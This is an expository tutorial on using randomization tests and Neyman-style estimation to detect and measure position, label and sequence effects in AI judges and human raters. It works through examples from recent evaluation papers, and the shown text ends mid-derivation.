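# Randomization-based inference for auditing position and order bias in AI judges and human raters

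## How judges and raters are affected by order, and what randomizing it means

Order bias is a change in an evaluator's verdict caused by the order in which material is presented. People who grade essays or compare chatbot answers are prone to it, and so are the language models that now do much of this work. Randomization-based inference can detect and measure this bias. Whoever runs the evaluation randomizes the order, records it, and uses the known probability of each possible order to calculate how large a difference between orders chance alone could produce. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Ronald Fisher laid the foundations of the method in the 1920s and 1930s. It requires no theory of how the evaluator decides, which is an advantage when the evaluator is a language model.

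A *judge* is a language model in this role, and a *rater* is a person doing the same task. A *verdict* is the choice or score that either returns for one presentation.

### What judges and raters do

Developers use AI judges to rank model outputs, fill public leaderboards and stand in for human preferences when training new models (Yagubyan, *The Coin Flip Judge?*, 2026). A judge can also pick the best of several candidate answers before the user sees any of them (Feng, Wang and colleagues, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, 2025). Developers often check a judge against the choices of human raters. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a seven-language test set for judges, employed 15 annotators at an average of $25 an hour. They took about 12 minutes per comparison because they also had to write a reason for every choice.

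In the simplest task, pairwise comparison, the judge or rater reads a question and two answers, then says which answer is better or calls a tie. Feng and colleagues write this as a function $J(Q, A_i, A_j)$, equal to 1 if answer $A_i$ is better, −1 if it is worse and 0 for a tie. One of the two answers has to come first, and the order can affect the verdict.

When ranking a list, a judge sees more answers and orders them from best to worst. The judges in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) ranked answers from five models at a time, and five answers can appear in 120 different orders.

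In a batch, the judge receives many separate items in one prompt and gives a verdict on each. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, had judges accept or reject 30 research proposals in a single prompt, as a funder might before a human panel meets. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, did the same with groups of 25 social-media comments or short student answers. People use batches mostly to save money, since the instructions appear once instead of 25 times.

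Order matters in practice. Mikhailov and colleagues gave 12 judges 2,205 pairs in both orders. On average, only 64.8% of verdicts stayed the same when the order was swapped, while the first slot won both times in 15.0% of comparisons and the second slot in 4.2%. Some of the changed verdicts are probably noise, since each judge answered only once per order, but noise alone would not be expected to favor the first slot. Results also varied widely between judges.

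### Position, label and sequence

People use "order bias" for at least three different things. A *position effect* is a change in a verdict caused by where an item appears within one presentation, such as second in a pair or seventh in a list. A *label effect* is a change caused by the name attached to the item, such as "A" or "B". A *sequence effect* is a change caused by what the judge or rater judged earlier in the same session or prompt.

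Position bias and label bias are easy to confuse because most prompts label the first answer "A" and the second "B". A judge that picks the first answer too often might favour either the position or the letter. Swapping the two texts doesn't separate these biases, because each text changes position and letter together. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges this problem in its own check, which moved the correct answer through four labelled slots. *PageRecall* (2026) describes the same problem with a system that too often chose option D, which was also the last option.

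To separate position effects from label effects, the auditor has to vary labels and positions independently. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) uses a reversed-index control, which numbers the options backwards so that the top option carries the last number. A preference that stays at the top is then a position effect, and one that follows the number is a label effect. For a pair of answers, this requires four displays instead of two. Many audits don't need to separate the effects. If a leaderboard always prints A before B, its operators mainly need the combined effect. From here on, "position effect" means the combined effect unless an experiment varied the labels separately.

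Sequence effects require more than one judgment. In one experiment in *AMEL* (2026), a model judged 21 items in a single conversation, so its earlier answers became part of the context for later items. Something similar happens when a judge rates a batch in one prompt. Xie and Alanwar point out that a judge writing its verdict on the twelfth of 25 items has read the other 24 items and the eleven verdicts it has already written. They therefore separately vary the item's slot, which items share its prompt, and the order of those neighbours. Neighbours later in the prompt don't fit either definition very well, because the judge has read them but not yet judged them. With human raters, the part of a sequence effect that comes from the particular items or conditions seen before is called carryover.

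### One pair, two potential verdicts

Take one question with two answers, one from an old model and one from a new model. Write $Y(1)$ for the verdict if the new answer comes first and $Y(0)$ for the verdict if the old answer comes first. In both cases the verdict is 1 if the judge prefers the new answer and 0 if it prefers the old one. These are the *potential outcomes* of the pair, the verdicts that the judge would give under each possible order, whether or not anyone observes them. The effect of putting the new answer first is $\tau = Y(1) - Y(0)$. Leaving ties aside, there are four kinds of pair:

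| New answer first: judge prefers | Old answer first: judge prefers | $\tau$ | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| new | new | 0 | order makes no difference |
| old | old | 0 | order makes no difference |
| new | old | +1 | whichever comes first wins |
| old | new | −1 | whichever comes second wins |

Suppose the judge sees the pair once, with the new answer first, and prefers the new answer. That verdict fits both the first row and the third, and we can't tell which applies because we don't observe the other potential outcome, the verdict with the new answer second.

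The table codes verdicts by answer rather than by slot, but the record must also keep the slot. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *OSCAR* that relabelling the preferred response as "A" in every record would erase the information needed to measure position effects.

With an AI judge, an auditor can fill in the missing entry by calling the model twice, once with the new answer first and once with the old answer first. A call in a fresh context contains only the instructions, the question and the two answers, and the model carries nothing over from earlier calls, so neither call influences the other. This holds only if the calls are separate and the same version of the model answers both. If the second call continues the first conversation, its prompt includes the earlier verdict.

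A judge may answer differently when asked the same thing again, which we call *call noise*. Yagubyan defines a judge's consistency over repeated trials that keep everything fixed, including the order of the responses, so any remaining variation is call noise. A noisy judge has a probability of preferring the new answer under each order, and the position effect for the pair is the difference between the two probabilities. One call per order gives only a rough estimate of that difference. Repeating the call in the same order measures the noise but does not change the position effect.

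Human raters are harder to audit than AI judges because a rater who has compared two answers remembers them, or at least remembers having formed an opinion. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a textbook by the statistician Peng Ding, explains the problem with the example of someone whose headache stays when they take no aspirin and goes away when they later take one. The headache might have gone away by itself, so the two observations don't reveal both potential outcomes for one person. The person before and the person after are two different experimental units, with four potential outcomes between them, and only two of the four are known.

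The same holds for a rater who sees the new answer first on Monday and the old answer first on Tuesday. On each day, we observe the rater's verdict under only one order. The change in verdict from Monday to Tuesday equals the position effect only if the rater's verdict under a given order would have been the same on both days. Ding calls the corresponding assumption about the headache strong and fundamentally untestable.

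### Four ways to set the order

The *assignment mechanism* is the known chance procedure that determined the order used in each presentation, and therefore which potential outcomes the auditor sees. *Causal Inference* (2017) defines it more generally as the probabilistic process that determines which potential outcomes are observed and which are missing. In practice, evaluators set the order in roughly four ways, not all of which involve chance.

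Some studies keep the order fixed. To compare a judge with human opinion, *MEDit-Bench* (2026) always showed the human-made video before the AI-made one, asked the judge three times and took the majority verdict. The majority vote reduces random variation between calls, but any advantage of the first position goes to the human video in all three runs. A fixed order involves no randomization, and we cannot tell from its verdicts alone what the other order would have produced.

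Flipping a coin for each pair gives it one order or the other with probability one half, independently of the other pairs. With four pairs, there are 16 possible assignments, each with probability 1/16. Another option is to pick exactly two of the four pairs at random and put the new answer first in those, which allows only six assignments, each with probability 1/6. Either procedure is fine, but the analysis has to use the probabilities for the one that was actually used. For lists, the equivalent of a coin flip is a fresh shuffle for every call.

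It helps if others can reproduce the draw. In *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*, Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2025) had a model answer a Bank of England household survey. They shuffled the response options for each simulated respondent using a separate random seed, a starting number from which the same software regenerates the same shuffle.

The number of random draws also matters. The *randomization unit* is whatever gets its own random draw, such as a pair, a batch or a rater. Li and Ding give the example of drawing a single random order and reusing it for every batch. This is only one draw, even with thousands of verdicts.

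Another practice is to show every pair in both orders, which Feng and colleagues call a symmetrized protocol. This involves no randomization, since every pair gets the same treatment, but it gives complete data. If the judge has no call noise, one can therefore calculate the average position effect over the tested pairs exactly. If there is noise, or if other pairs are of interest, the error bars have to come from repeated calls or from how the pairs were chosen.

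Finally, systematic rotation is a form of *counterbalancing*, which means arranging orders so that each item appears equally often in each position, whether or not chance is used. A simple version puts the new answer first in every odd-numbered pair. Li and Ding use a more careful version, the Williams square, for batches. For four items, it could consist of the orders 1-2-4-3, 2-3-1-4, 3-4-2-1 and 4-1-3-2. Every item appears once in each position and comes directly after every other item exactly once.

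Rotation can cancel a preference for a slot without randomization. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) includes a test in which models had to pick the correct option of four without seeing the question. Suppose a model ignores the content and picks the four slots with probabilities $p_1$ to $p_4$. If the correct option appears in each slot in turn, the model's average hit rate is $(p_1+p_2+p_3+p_4)/4$, which is exactly one quarter however strong the preference.

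But a fixed rotation provides no probabilities for a test. It can also give biased results if its pattern lines up with one in the data, for instance if the file alternates easy and hard questions. Randomly assigning the real items to the square's labels ("1", "2", and so on) solves both problems. For four items there are 24 equally likely assignments. Li and Ding make a new draw for each complete square, so the randomization unit is the whole square of batches, not the single batch.

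### What the draw can support

A known chance procedure allows two styles of analysis. *On the Foundations of the Design-Based Approach* (Aronow, Jang and Offer-Westort, 2025) traces the classical difference between them to the source of randomness. *Design-based inference* treats the potential outcomes as fixed, though mostly unknown, and relies only on the randomness in the draw of the order. *Model-based inference* starts from a formula for how verdicts arise that includes chance.

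The core of the formula that Liu and colleagues use is a good example. The probability that the judge prefers the answer in the first slot is

$$p = \sigma\big(\gamma\,(s_{\text{first}} - s_{\text{second}}) + \beta\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $s$ is the quality score of the model that wrote each answer, $\gamma$ measures how strongly the judge responds to differences in quality, and $\beta$ is the judge's preference for the first slot. If two answers are equally good and $\beta = 1$, the judge picks the first one 73% of the time. Fitting the formula to data estimates the quality scores and position effects together, and the fitted formula predicts verdicts on comparisons nobody has run. For batches, Li and Ding use a formula from the same family that lets the previous verdict shift the probability of the next.

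This approach requires the formula to be about right. The one above gives each judge a single $\beta$ for all pairs, so it assumes that the first slot has the same effect, on this scale, for a poem as for a piece of code. Design-based inference allows every pair to have its own effect. It needs an accurate account of how the orders were drawn and, in its standard form, an assumption of *no interference*, meaning that the verdict on one pair does not depend on the order that another pair received. Separate calls meet this assumption almost by construction, but batches don't guarantee it because the items share a prompt.

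The two styles can also be combined. *Limitations of design-based causal inference and A/B testing* (2017) describes a "model-assisted" approach, in which a formula helps choose the design or correct an estimate.

The *estimand*, the exact quantity an analysis is meant to estimate, could be the average position effect over the 500 pairs in a test set or the average over all the pairs the judge will ever evaluate. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) show in *Sampling-based vs. Design-based Uncertainty in Regression Analysis* that these involve separate kinds of uncertainty. Randomly assigning the order supports conclusions about the tested pairs, however they were chosen. Conclusions about a wider population require those pairs to be a random sample from it, or some argument that they resemble one. An auditor who shows all 500 pairs in both orders to a noise-free judge knows the first average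 exactly but may still have a poor estimate of the second.

Few test sets are random samples from a larger population. Mikhailov and colleagues picked 100 English instructions by hand from an existing collection, preferring ones whose answers a non-specialist could assess. They then drew 20 of the 100 at random, five from each of the collection's four sources, to translate into other languages. The random draw supports generalizing from the 20 instructions to the 100, but not from the 100 to what people ask a chatbot.

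## Testing for a position effect with the coin flips alone

An auditor who has shuffled the order can first test whether it made any difference at all. The test goes back to an experiment that Fisher (1956) describes in *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea*, first published in 1935. A woman said she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. Fisher planned to give her eight cups in random order, four of each kind, and ask her to pick out the four with the milk in first.

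There are 70 ways to choose four cups from eight. If she can't taste the difference, her choice is unrelated to the order the dice or cards produced, so she picks the right four with probability 1/70, or 1.4%. She gets at least three of the four right with probability 17/70, about 24%. Fisher would therefore accept only a perfect score as evidence.

The cups will also differ in temperature, thickness and strength of tea, and Fisher thought it hopeless to make them equal in every respect. Suppose all the milk-first cups contain sugar and the others don't. A woman who sorts by sugar will then get every cup right or every cup wrong, and a perfect score has probability 1/2. Now suppose that four cups contain sugar and the experimenter draws the four milk-first cups at random afterwards. If she sorts by sugar, a perfect score has probability only 1/70. The random draw protects the test in the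 same way against differences that nobody has thought of.

### The test for pairs of answers

For pair $i$, let $Z_i = 1$ if a fair coin puts answer A first and $Z_i = 0$ if it puts B first. Let $W_i = 1$ if the judge chooses A and $W_i = 0$ if it chooses B. Under the *sharp null hypothesis*, the order does not affect the verdict on any pair, so each $W_i$ would have been the same whichever way the coin fell.

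The answer shown first wins when $Z_i = W_i$. Under the sharp null there are only two cases:

- The judge would choose A in either order. The first answer then wins if the coin puts A first, which has probability 1/2.
- The judge would choose B in either order. The first answer then wins if the coin puts B first, which also has probability 1/2.

So the first answer wins with probability exactly 1/2 in every pair, however good or bad the two answers are. The flips are independent, so the number $S$ of first-place wins in $n$ pairs follows a binomial distribution:

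$$P(S \ge s) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{k=s}^{n}\binom{n}{k}.$$

Suppose the first answer wins 15 of 20 pairs. Of the 1,048,576 possible sequences of 20 flips, 21,700 give 15 or more first-place wins, so the one-sided p-value is 0.0207. Some judges favour the second slot, so an auditor with no direction in mind beforehand should double this to 0.041. The calculation is the same even if A is the better answer in all 20 pairs, because the number of first-place wins is then the number of times the coin put A first.

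Call noise doesn't spoil the test either. Hemerik and Goeman (2019), in *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea*, write the null hypothesis as independence between the responses and the random assignment. This covers a taster who guesses at random, and also one who has a favourite pattern. For a noisy judge, let $q_i$ be the probability of choosing A, the same in either order. Then

$$P(\text{first answer wins}) = \tfrac12 q_i + \tfrac12(1-q_i) = \tfrac12.$$

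If the verdicts don't depend on the coins, the coins are still fair and independent given the whole list of verdicts, including their noise. This holds even if the noise is correlated between pairs, for instance because the provider updates the model halfway through the audit.

Under the sharp null, a tied pair would tie in either order, so the auditor can drop ties and let $n$ be the number of remaining pairs. With call noise, dropping ties is still valid if order doesn't change the chance of a tie.

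### What goes wrong without a random order

Suppose a judge ignores position and picks A with probability $q$, while the evaluation puts A first with probability $\pi$. Then

$$P(\text{first answer wins}) = \tfrac12 + 2\left(\pi-\tfrac12\right)\left(q-\tfrac12\right).$$

This equals 1/2 only if the order is fair or the answers are evenly matched. If A always comes first, it equals $q$, and 15 wins in 20 for the first answer may just mean that A was usually better. Even with a smaller imbalance, such as $\pi = 0.6$ with $q = 0.7$, the first answer wins 54% of the time, which over 5,000 comparisons would look like overwhelming evidence of a position effect that doesn't exist.

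This seems to be a problem for a published result. Yagubyan asked two OpenAI models to compare the same two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question, and took the majority verdict for each question. With GPT-4o-mini, "A" won 21 of the 29 questions, and the binomial test above, usually called a sign test, gave p = 0.024. With GPT-4.1-mini, "A" won 17 of 29 (p = 0.458). Yagubyan concludes that GPT-4o-mini has a significant bias towards the first position.

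The calculation for GPT-4o-mini is right, but it's unclear what "A" means. Yagubyan writes in the methods section that the order was random across trials, and in the results that A was the answer presented first. But in the limitations section, response A is GPT-4o-mini's answer and response B is GPT-4o's, and Yagubyan concedes that the judge may have favoured its own model's work. These descriptions can't all be true of the same "A", because if the order changes between trials, the answer presented first doesn't always come from the same model.

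The letters A and B more likely stood for particular answers than for slots. On one reasoning question both judges chose B in all 50 trials, and on five other questions both chose A in all 50. If the letters meant slots and the order was random, both judges would have had to pick whatever came second 50 times in a row on the first question, and whatever came first 50 times in a row on each of the others. If the letters stood for particular answers, 21 of 29 measures a preference for GPT-4o-mini's answers if the order was random, and mixes that preference with position if the order was fixed. Either way, p = 0.024 doesn't test for a position effect. Such a test requires a record of the order in each trial.

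A smaller problem is that Yagubyan counted three tied questions as losses for A in the GPT-4.1-mini test. Without the ties, A won 17 of 26 questions, and the p-value drops from 0.458 to about 0.17.

### Redrawing the order

The binomial formula works for fair, independent flips and a simple count. For other procedures and other measures, the auditor can get the p-value by simulation:

1. Choose a statistic $T$ that should be large if order matters, ideally before seeing any verdicts.
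2. Calculate $T$ from the actual orders and verdicts.
3. Keep the verdicts as they are, draw a new set of orders by the procedure that the evaluation really used, and calculate $T$ again. Do this $B$ times.
4. Let $b$ be the number of redraws in which $T$ is at least as large as the actual value. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+b}{B+1}.$$

We can keep the verdicts fixed because, under the sharp null, they would have been the same in any other order. The added 1 counts the actual order, which is also a draw from the procedure. Under the null, the actual $T$ and the $B$ simulated values therefore come from the same distribution, so the actual $T$ falls in the top 5% at most 5% of the time. If none of 999 redraws gives a $T$ as extreme as the actual one, the p-value is 0.001.

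Many programs leave out the 1 and report $b/B$, which can be exactly zero. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) reports that this understates the p-value by about $1/B$ in most published cases. The error is tiny for a single test with many redraws, but it can matter when correcting for thousands of tests. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the conditions under which the formula with the added 1 is exact.

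The p-value depends on the procedure that the evaluation actually used to set the order. Suppose the auditor put A first in exactly 10 of the 20 pairs, chosen at random. A won 8 of those 10 and 3 of the other 10, so the first answer again won 15 times. There are now 184,756 possible orders instead of about a million, and the one-sided p-value is 0.035 instead of 0.021. If a single coin flip had set the order for all 20 pairs, there would be only two possible orders, and the p-value could never be below 1/2.

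Which draw is better depends partly on how strict the test has to be. Fisher considered tossing a coin for each cup, which gives 256 patterns, so that a taster with one mistake would still do better than chance at the 5% level (9/256, or 3.5%). He preferred the four-four split for people, because the coin might occasionally make all eight cups alike and bewilder the taster. Hemerik and Goeman simulated a similar choice with eight units and a large effect. At the 5% level the even split detected the effect 97% of the time and independent flips 93%. At the 1% level the even split never detected it, because its p-value can't go below 1/70, while independent flips still succeeded 70% of the time. (They excluded the two patterns in which all eight units get the same treatment.)

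### From a test to an interval

A small p-value doesn't measure how large the effect is. The auditor can assess its size by testing many possible values and keeping those not rejected, which statisticians call inverting the test.

This requires a hypothesis that fills in the missing verdicts. Zhang and Zhao (2022), in *What is a randomization test?*, use the hypothesis that the effect is the same number $\tau$ for every unit. In the notation of potential outcomes, the outcome that unit $i$ would have had under assignment $z$ is then

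$$Y_i(z) = Y_i + (z - Z_i)\,\tau,$$

where $Y_i$ is the observed outcome. For each candidate $\tau$, the auditor subtracts $\tau$ from the outcomes with $Z_i = 1$ and tests whether any effect remains.

Suppose a judge scores both answers in eight pairs, and the outcome is A's score minus B's. The judge sees A first in four randomly chosen pairs, where the margins are 3, 4, 5 and 6 points, and B first in the other four, where they are −1, 0, 1 and 2. The averages differ by 4 points. The two groups don't overlap, so with 70 possible assignments the two-sided p-value is 2/70, or 0.029. Subtracting less than 1 point from the first group leaves the groups separated, so the test rejects every effect below 1. Subtracting more than 7 points separates them in the opposite order, so the test rejects those effects too. Subtracting 1 to 7 points makes the groups touch or overlap, and the p-value rises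 to at least 4/70, or 0.057. The 95% interval therefore runs from 1 to 7 points, and it is wide because there are only eight pairs.

The assumption of a constant effect is weak because position may well matter more for some pairs than for others. It is close to useless when verdicts are binary choices between A and B, because a constant effect of +1 would mean that the answer shown first won every time. With such verdicts, an auditor will usually do better to estimate the average effect directly, using a variance estimate that lets effects differ between pairs.

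### What a rejection does and doesn't establish

If we reject the sharp null, we can conclude that order changed some verdicts, but not that the average position effect differs from zero or that the judge favours the first slot overall.

The converse problem is that opposite effects can cancel. Let $n_+$ be the number of pairs in which whichever answer comes first wins, and $n_-$ the number in which whichever comes second wins. For a judge without call noise, the expected number of first-place wins is

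$$\frac{n}{2} + \frac{n_+ - n_-}{2}.$$

Suppose a judge always picks the first slot in 5 of 20 pairs and always picks the second in another 5, whichever response is there. The expected number of first-slot picks is 10, the same as for a judge that ignores order, so the count will almost never reveal that half the verdicts depend on position.

A different statistic might detect an effect that the total misses. Suppose the first answer wins 15 of 20 coding pairs but only 5 of 20 writing pairs. The total is 20 of 40, the average expected by chance. The auditor could instead square the distance of each category's count from 10 and add the two squares. Under the sharp null, the probability of a sum at least as large as the observed one is about 0.007. Both tests are valid, meaning that they reject a true sharp null no more often than they should, but they differ in *power*, the chance of detecting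 an effect that exists. However, an auditor who tries twenty statistics and reports the smallest p-value no longer has a valid test.

Often people care about the *weak null*, the hypothesis that the average effect of position is zero, even if position changes individual verdicts. Someone running a leaderboard, for example, might tolerate position effects that balance out. The weak null doesn't determine what the verdicts would have been in the other order, so it doesn't directly justify redrawing the coin flips. *Randomization Tests for Weak Null Hypotheses in Randomized Experiments* (Wu and Ding, 2018) shows that the usual procedure can still work, depending on the test statistic.

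A test based on the count of first-place wins remains valid when order-sensitive pairs offset one another. With a fair coin for each pair, these pairs contribute a fixed number of first-place wins, so the count varies less than the binomial formula assumes and false rejections become rarer. Wu and Ding reach a similar conclusion for experiments with fixed group sizes. If binary outcomes have equal averages in both groups, their variances are also equal, and a test based on the plain difference in averages is valid in large samples.

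Scores are more troublesome. Suppose an auditor scores 100 items and puts 20 of them, chosen at random, in the first slot. The average score is the same in either slot, but the standard deviation is 3 points in the first and 1 in the second. Redrawing the assignment mixes the two sets of scores, so the simulated first-slot groups consist mostly of the less variable second-slot scores. The simulated differences in average score therefore vary less than the real difference would across random assignments. By a large-sample calculation, a test at the 5% level would wrongly reject the weak null about 15% to 22% of the time, depending on how each item's two potential scores are related.

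The remedy is to *studentize*, which means dividing the difference in averages by its estimated standard error:

$$t = \frac{\bar Y_1 - \bar Y_0}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1 + s_0^2/n_0}}.$$

Here $\bar Y_1$, $s_1$ and $n_1$ are the average, standard deviation and number of scores in the first slot, and the other symbols are the same quantities for the second. The auditor recalculates the ratio, including its denominator, for each redraw. Wu and Ding prove that the resulting test is exact for the sharp null in samples of any size, and that in large samples it rejects a true weak null no more often than the nominal rate. Inverting the test also gives an interval that covers the average effect in large samples, even if effects vary. The plain difference also works when the two groups are the same size, but Wu and Ding recommend studentizing in general, and it takes almost no extra computation.

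The size and direction of the error depend on the design. In a setting that *Randomization Inference* (2024) analyses, the unstudentized test rejects the weak null too rarely, and studentizing restores the intended error rate in large samples. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) extends the approach to experiments that switch a whole system back and forth between treatments. It allows the probability of treatment to differ between sessions and weights the outcomes accordingly. An auditor whose coin has a different probability of heads in different batches could weight outcomes in a similar way.

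### Randomization tests and permutation tests

Software for these calculations often uses the label "permutation test", a term that overlaps confusingly with "randomization test". *On the term "randomization test"* (2023) documents how authors came to use "randomization test" even for data that nobody had randomized. Zhang and Zhao sensibly propose using "randomization" for the basis of the inference, which is a physical act by the experimenter, and "permutation" for a way of computing the p-value. They call a test without that physical act a *quasi-randomization test*.

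The distinction matters for old evaluation logs. If a website put whichever answer arrived first in the first slot, an auditor can still shuffle the recorded orders on a computer and get a p-value. But that p-value is valid only if pairs with A first were otherwise comparable to pairs with B first, and they may not be, since quick answers may be shorter or easier to write. Setting the order by coin flip would have made the two groups comparable on average, whereas an auditor who shuffles the orders afterward has to assume that they were.

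Zhang and Zhao show how much the choice of statistic can matter, using a trial at an Australian hospital that withdrew weekend services such as physiotherapy from six wards, one ward a month. The experimenters randomized only the order of the wards, so there were 720 possible orders. Redrawing that order gave a p-value of 0.083 for the simple difference in log length of stay, with a 90% interval from −0.09 to 0.72. Adjusting for ward reduced the p-value to 0.004 and narrowed the interval to between 0.06 and 0.30. Both analyses are valid, but the second uses a more powerful statistic.

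They then shuffled which ward each patient had visited, although patients hadn't been assigned to wards at random. Most of the p-values became smaller, but the intervals without the adjustment (0.30 to 0.42) and with it (0.04 to 0.19) didn't overlap. The wards had different specialties, so patients weren't interchangeable between them.

Hemerik and Goeman add that a permutation test on unrandomized data needs its set of rearrangements to form a *group*, while a randomization test does not. Among other things, this means that doing two allowed rearrangements in a row must give another allowed one. Some researchers have used only "balanced" rearrangements, which swap exactly half of each sample with the other, and these tend to produce far too many false rejections. In a randomization test, if the auditor picks 50 acceptable orders in advance and draws one of them at random, comparing the result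 with those 50 is valid, whatever their structure. *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (2022) likewise shows that the calculation is valid if the actual assignment was drawn at random from the set, but not in general otherwise.

### When one change affects many verdicts

A test can also go wrong by counting the wrong thing. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (Helm and Priebe, 2026) studies surveys in which language models play consumers. Each simulated shopper, or persona, reads a message about a product and says whether they would buy it. Models are sensitive to wording, so a careful surveyor tries several paraphrases of each message. The natural way to compare two messages is to find which one each persona prefers and apply a sign test, or the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also uses the sizes of the differences.

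A check of these tests compared some paraphrases of a message about sneakers with others, from a set of 50. Both sides described the same product, so a test at the 5% level should have found a difference about 5% of the time. With 50 personas, the sign test found one between 31% and 72% of the time, depending on the model and the number of paraphrases and repeats, excluding one model that always said yes. Some paraphrases made nearly every persona more inclined to buy, so 50 personas leaning the same way were closer to one piece of evidence than to 50.

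The sign test failed in the experiment because the two sides used different sentences with different shifts. The printed formula doesn't quite capture this. It gives matching paraphrases of the two messages the same shift, which would cancel in the comparison and leave the test valid.

Helm and Priebe propose a replacement test that treats the paraphrase as the unit. For each pair of paraphrases, it averages the difference between messages over all personas, then randomly flips the sign of that average. On the same data, this test rejected between 2% and 8% of the time. It is still a quasi-randomization test, because the paraphrases were not randomly assigned to messages, and it relies on the two sets of paraphrases being interchangeable if the messages are equally appealing.

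The test also needs enough paraphrases. Helm and Priebe state that it is exact for any number, but five pairs allow only 32 sign patterns, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. Any rejection at the 5% level with five pairs must come from random error in the simulated p-value, which their algorithm calculates without the added 1. For one 14-billion-parameter Mistral model, increasing the number of paraphrases from 5 to 20 while reducing the repeats of each from 20 to 5 raised the test's detection rate for a difference between sneakers and boots from 49% to 100%.

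A test for position effects can be designed to avoid the problem. If each persona gets its own coin flip for the order, the sign test on first-place wins is valid no matter how strongly a paraphrase sways all the personas together, because under the sharp null the coins are fair whatever the verdicts are. But if one flip sets the order for everyone who sees a paraphrase, there are only as many random draws as paraphrases, so the auditor has to redraw the order for each paraphrase as a whole.

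## Estimating the size of a position effect and its uncertainty

An auditor who finds that order matters will also want to know how much. If the first answer wins 51% of the time, the bias may not be worth fixing, but at 65% it could easily change a leaderboard. Neyman's approach estimates the average effect and its uncertainty without assuming that the effect is the same for every pair.

### The average position effect

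For pair $i$, let $W_i(1)$ be the verdict when answer A comes first and $W_i(0)$ the verdict when A comes second, where 1 means that the judge chooses A and 0 that it chooses B. The *average position effect* over $n$ pairs is

$$\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tau_i, \qquad \tau_i = W_i(1) - W_i(0).$$

The position effect $\tau_i$ is how much an answer's win rate rises when it moves from second position to first. Swapping which answer we call A leaves $\tau_i$ unchanged.

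Audits often report the first-place win rate instead. If A comes first, the first answer wins when $W_i(1)=1$. If B comes first, the first answer wins when $W_i(0)=0$. Averaged over the two orders, the first-place win rate for the pair is

$$p_i = \frac{W_i(1) + 1 - W_i(0)}{2} = \frac{1+\tau_i}{2},$$

and over all pairs it is $p = (1+\tau)/2$. A first-place rate of 60% therefore means that $\tau = 0.2$. An auditor who observes a rate $\hat p$ estimates $\tau$ as $2\hat p - 1$, with twice the standard error.

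The position effect probably differs between pairs. *DIAL* (2026) cites earlier work showing that sensitivity to order varies with the judge, the task and the difficulty of the comparison. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), some judges' verdicts depended on order when only one answer displayed citations, but the same judges always called a tie between two identical answers without citations. This doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that position bias emerges only when citations appear, because a judge may simply notice that two texts are identical. Two different answers without citations could still produce a position effect. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that the effect is the same for every pair.

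### Error bars when each pair appears once

Suppose a judge without call noise picks whichever answer is shown first in 30% of pairs, whichever is shown second in 10%, and the same answer in either order in the other 60%. Then $\tau = 0.3 - 0.1 = 0.2$ and $p = 0.6$.

Suppose the auditor shows each of $n$ pairs once and flips a fair coin for the order. In the 40% of pairs that are sensitive to order, the coin has no influence on whether the first answer wins. In the other 60%, the first answer wins if the coin happens to put the judge's favourite there, which has probability 1/2 and variance 1/4. The true variance of the first-place rate is therefore

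$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.25}{n} = \frac{0.15}{n}.$$

The usual binomial formula for the variance, $p(1-p)/n$, gives $0.24/n$. With 200 pairs, the binomial standard error is 0.035 and the true one is 0.027, so a 95% interval based on the binomial formula would contain the true rate almost 99% of the time.

The binomial formula gives too large a variance because it assumes the first answer has a 60% chance of winning in every pair. The chance is actually 1 for some pairs, 0 for others and 1/2 for the rest. The coin flips produce a variance of only 0.15 per pair, but the formula gives $0.24 = 0.15 + 0.09$ because it also includes the variance of these chances across pairs, which is 0.09.

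### The term that nobody can see

Neyman first derived this kind of result in 1923 for crop varieties on field plots, in *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments*. The paper considers a fixed split. For an audit, that means putting A first in exactly $n_1$ pairs, chosen at random, and second in the other $n_0$. The estimate $\hat\tau$ is A's win rate when first minus its win rate when second, and its variance is

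$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\tau) = \frac{1}{n_1}\,S_1^2 + \frac{1}{n_0}\,S_0^2 - \frac{1}{n}\,S_\tau^2.$$

Here $S_1^2$ is the variance, across all $n$ pairs, of the verdicts the judge would give with A first. $S_0^2$ is the corresponding variance with A second, and $S_\tau^2$ is the variance of the individual effects $\tau_i$.

In the example, suppose the judge prefers A in half of the pairs where order makes no difference. A then wins 60% of pairs when first and 40% when second, so $S_1^2$ and $S_0^2$ are both about 0.24, while $S_\tau^2$ is about 0.36. With 100 pairs in each group, the variance of $\hat\tau$ is $0.0024 + 0.0024 - 0.0018 = 0.0030$. Its standard error is therefore 0.055, twice the standard error of 0.027 we found earlier for the first-place rate.

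The auditor can estimate $S_1^2$ from the pairs with A first and $S_0^2$ from the rest. But $S_\tau^2$ also depends on how the verdicts in the two orders covary across pairs, and the auditor sees only one verdict per pair. For all three judges below, A wins 60% of the time when first and 40% when second, so an auditor with single-order data can't distinguish them.

| Always picks first | Always picks second | Ignores order | True standard error of first-place rate, 200 pairs |
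|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 80% | 0.032 |
| 30% | 10% | 60% | 0.027 |
| 60% | 40% | 0% | 0 |

The last judge looks only at position, so the first answer wins exactly 60% of the pairs however the coins fall.

Neyman's solution was to assume the worst. Imai (2008), in *Variance identification and efficiency analysis in randomized experiments under the matched-pair design*, quotes Neyman's advice to set the unknown correlation between the two potential outcomes to 1. In the example it is really 0.25. The estimator in common use today simply drops the last term:

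$$\hat V = \frac{s_1^2}{n_1} + \frac{s_0^2}{n_0},$$

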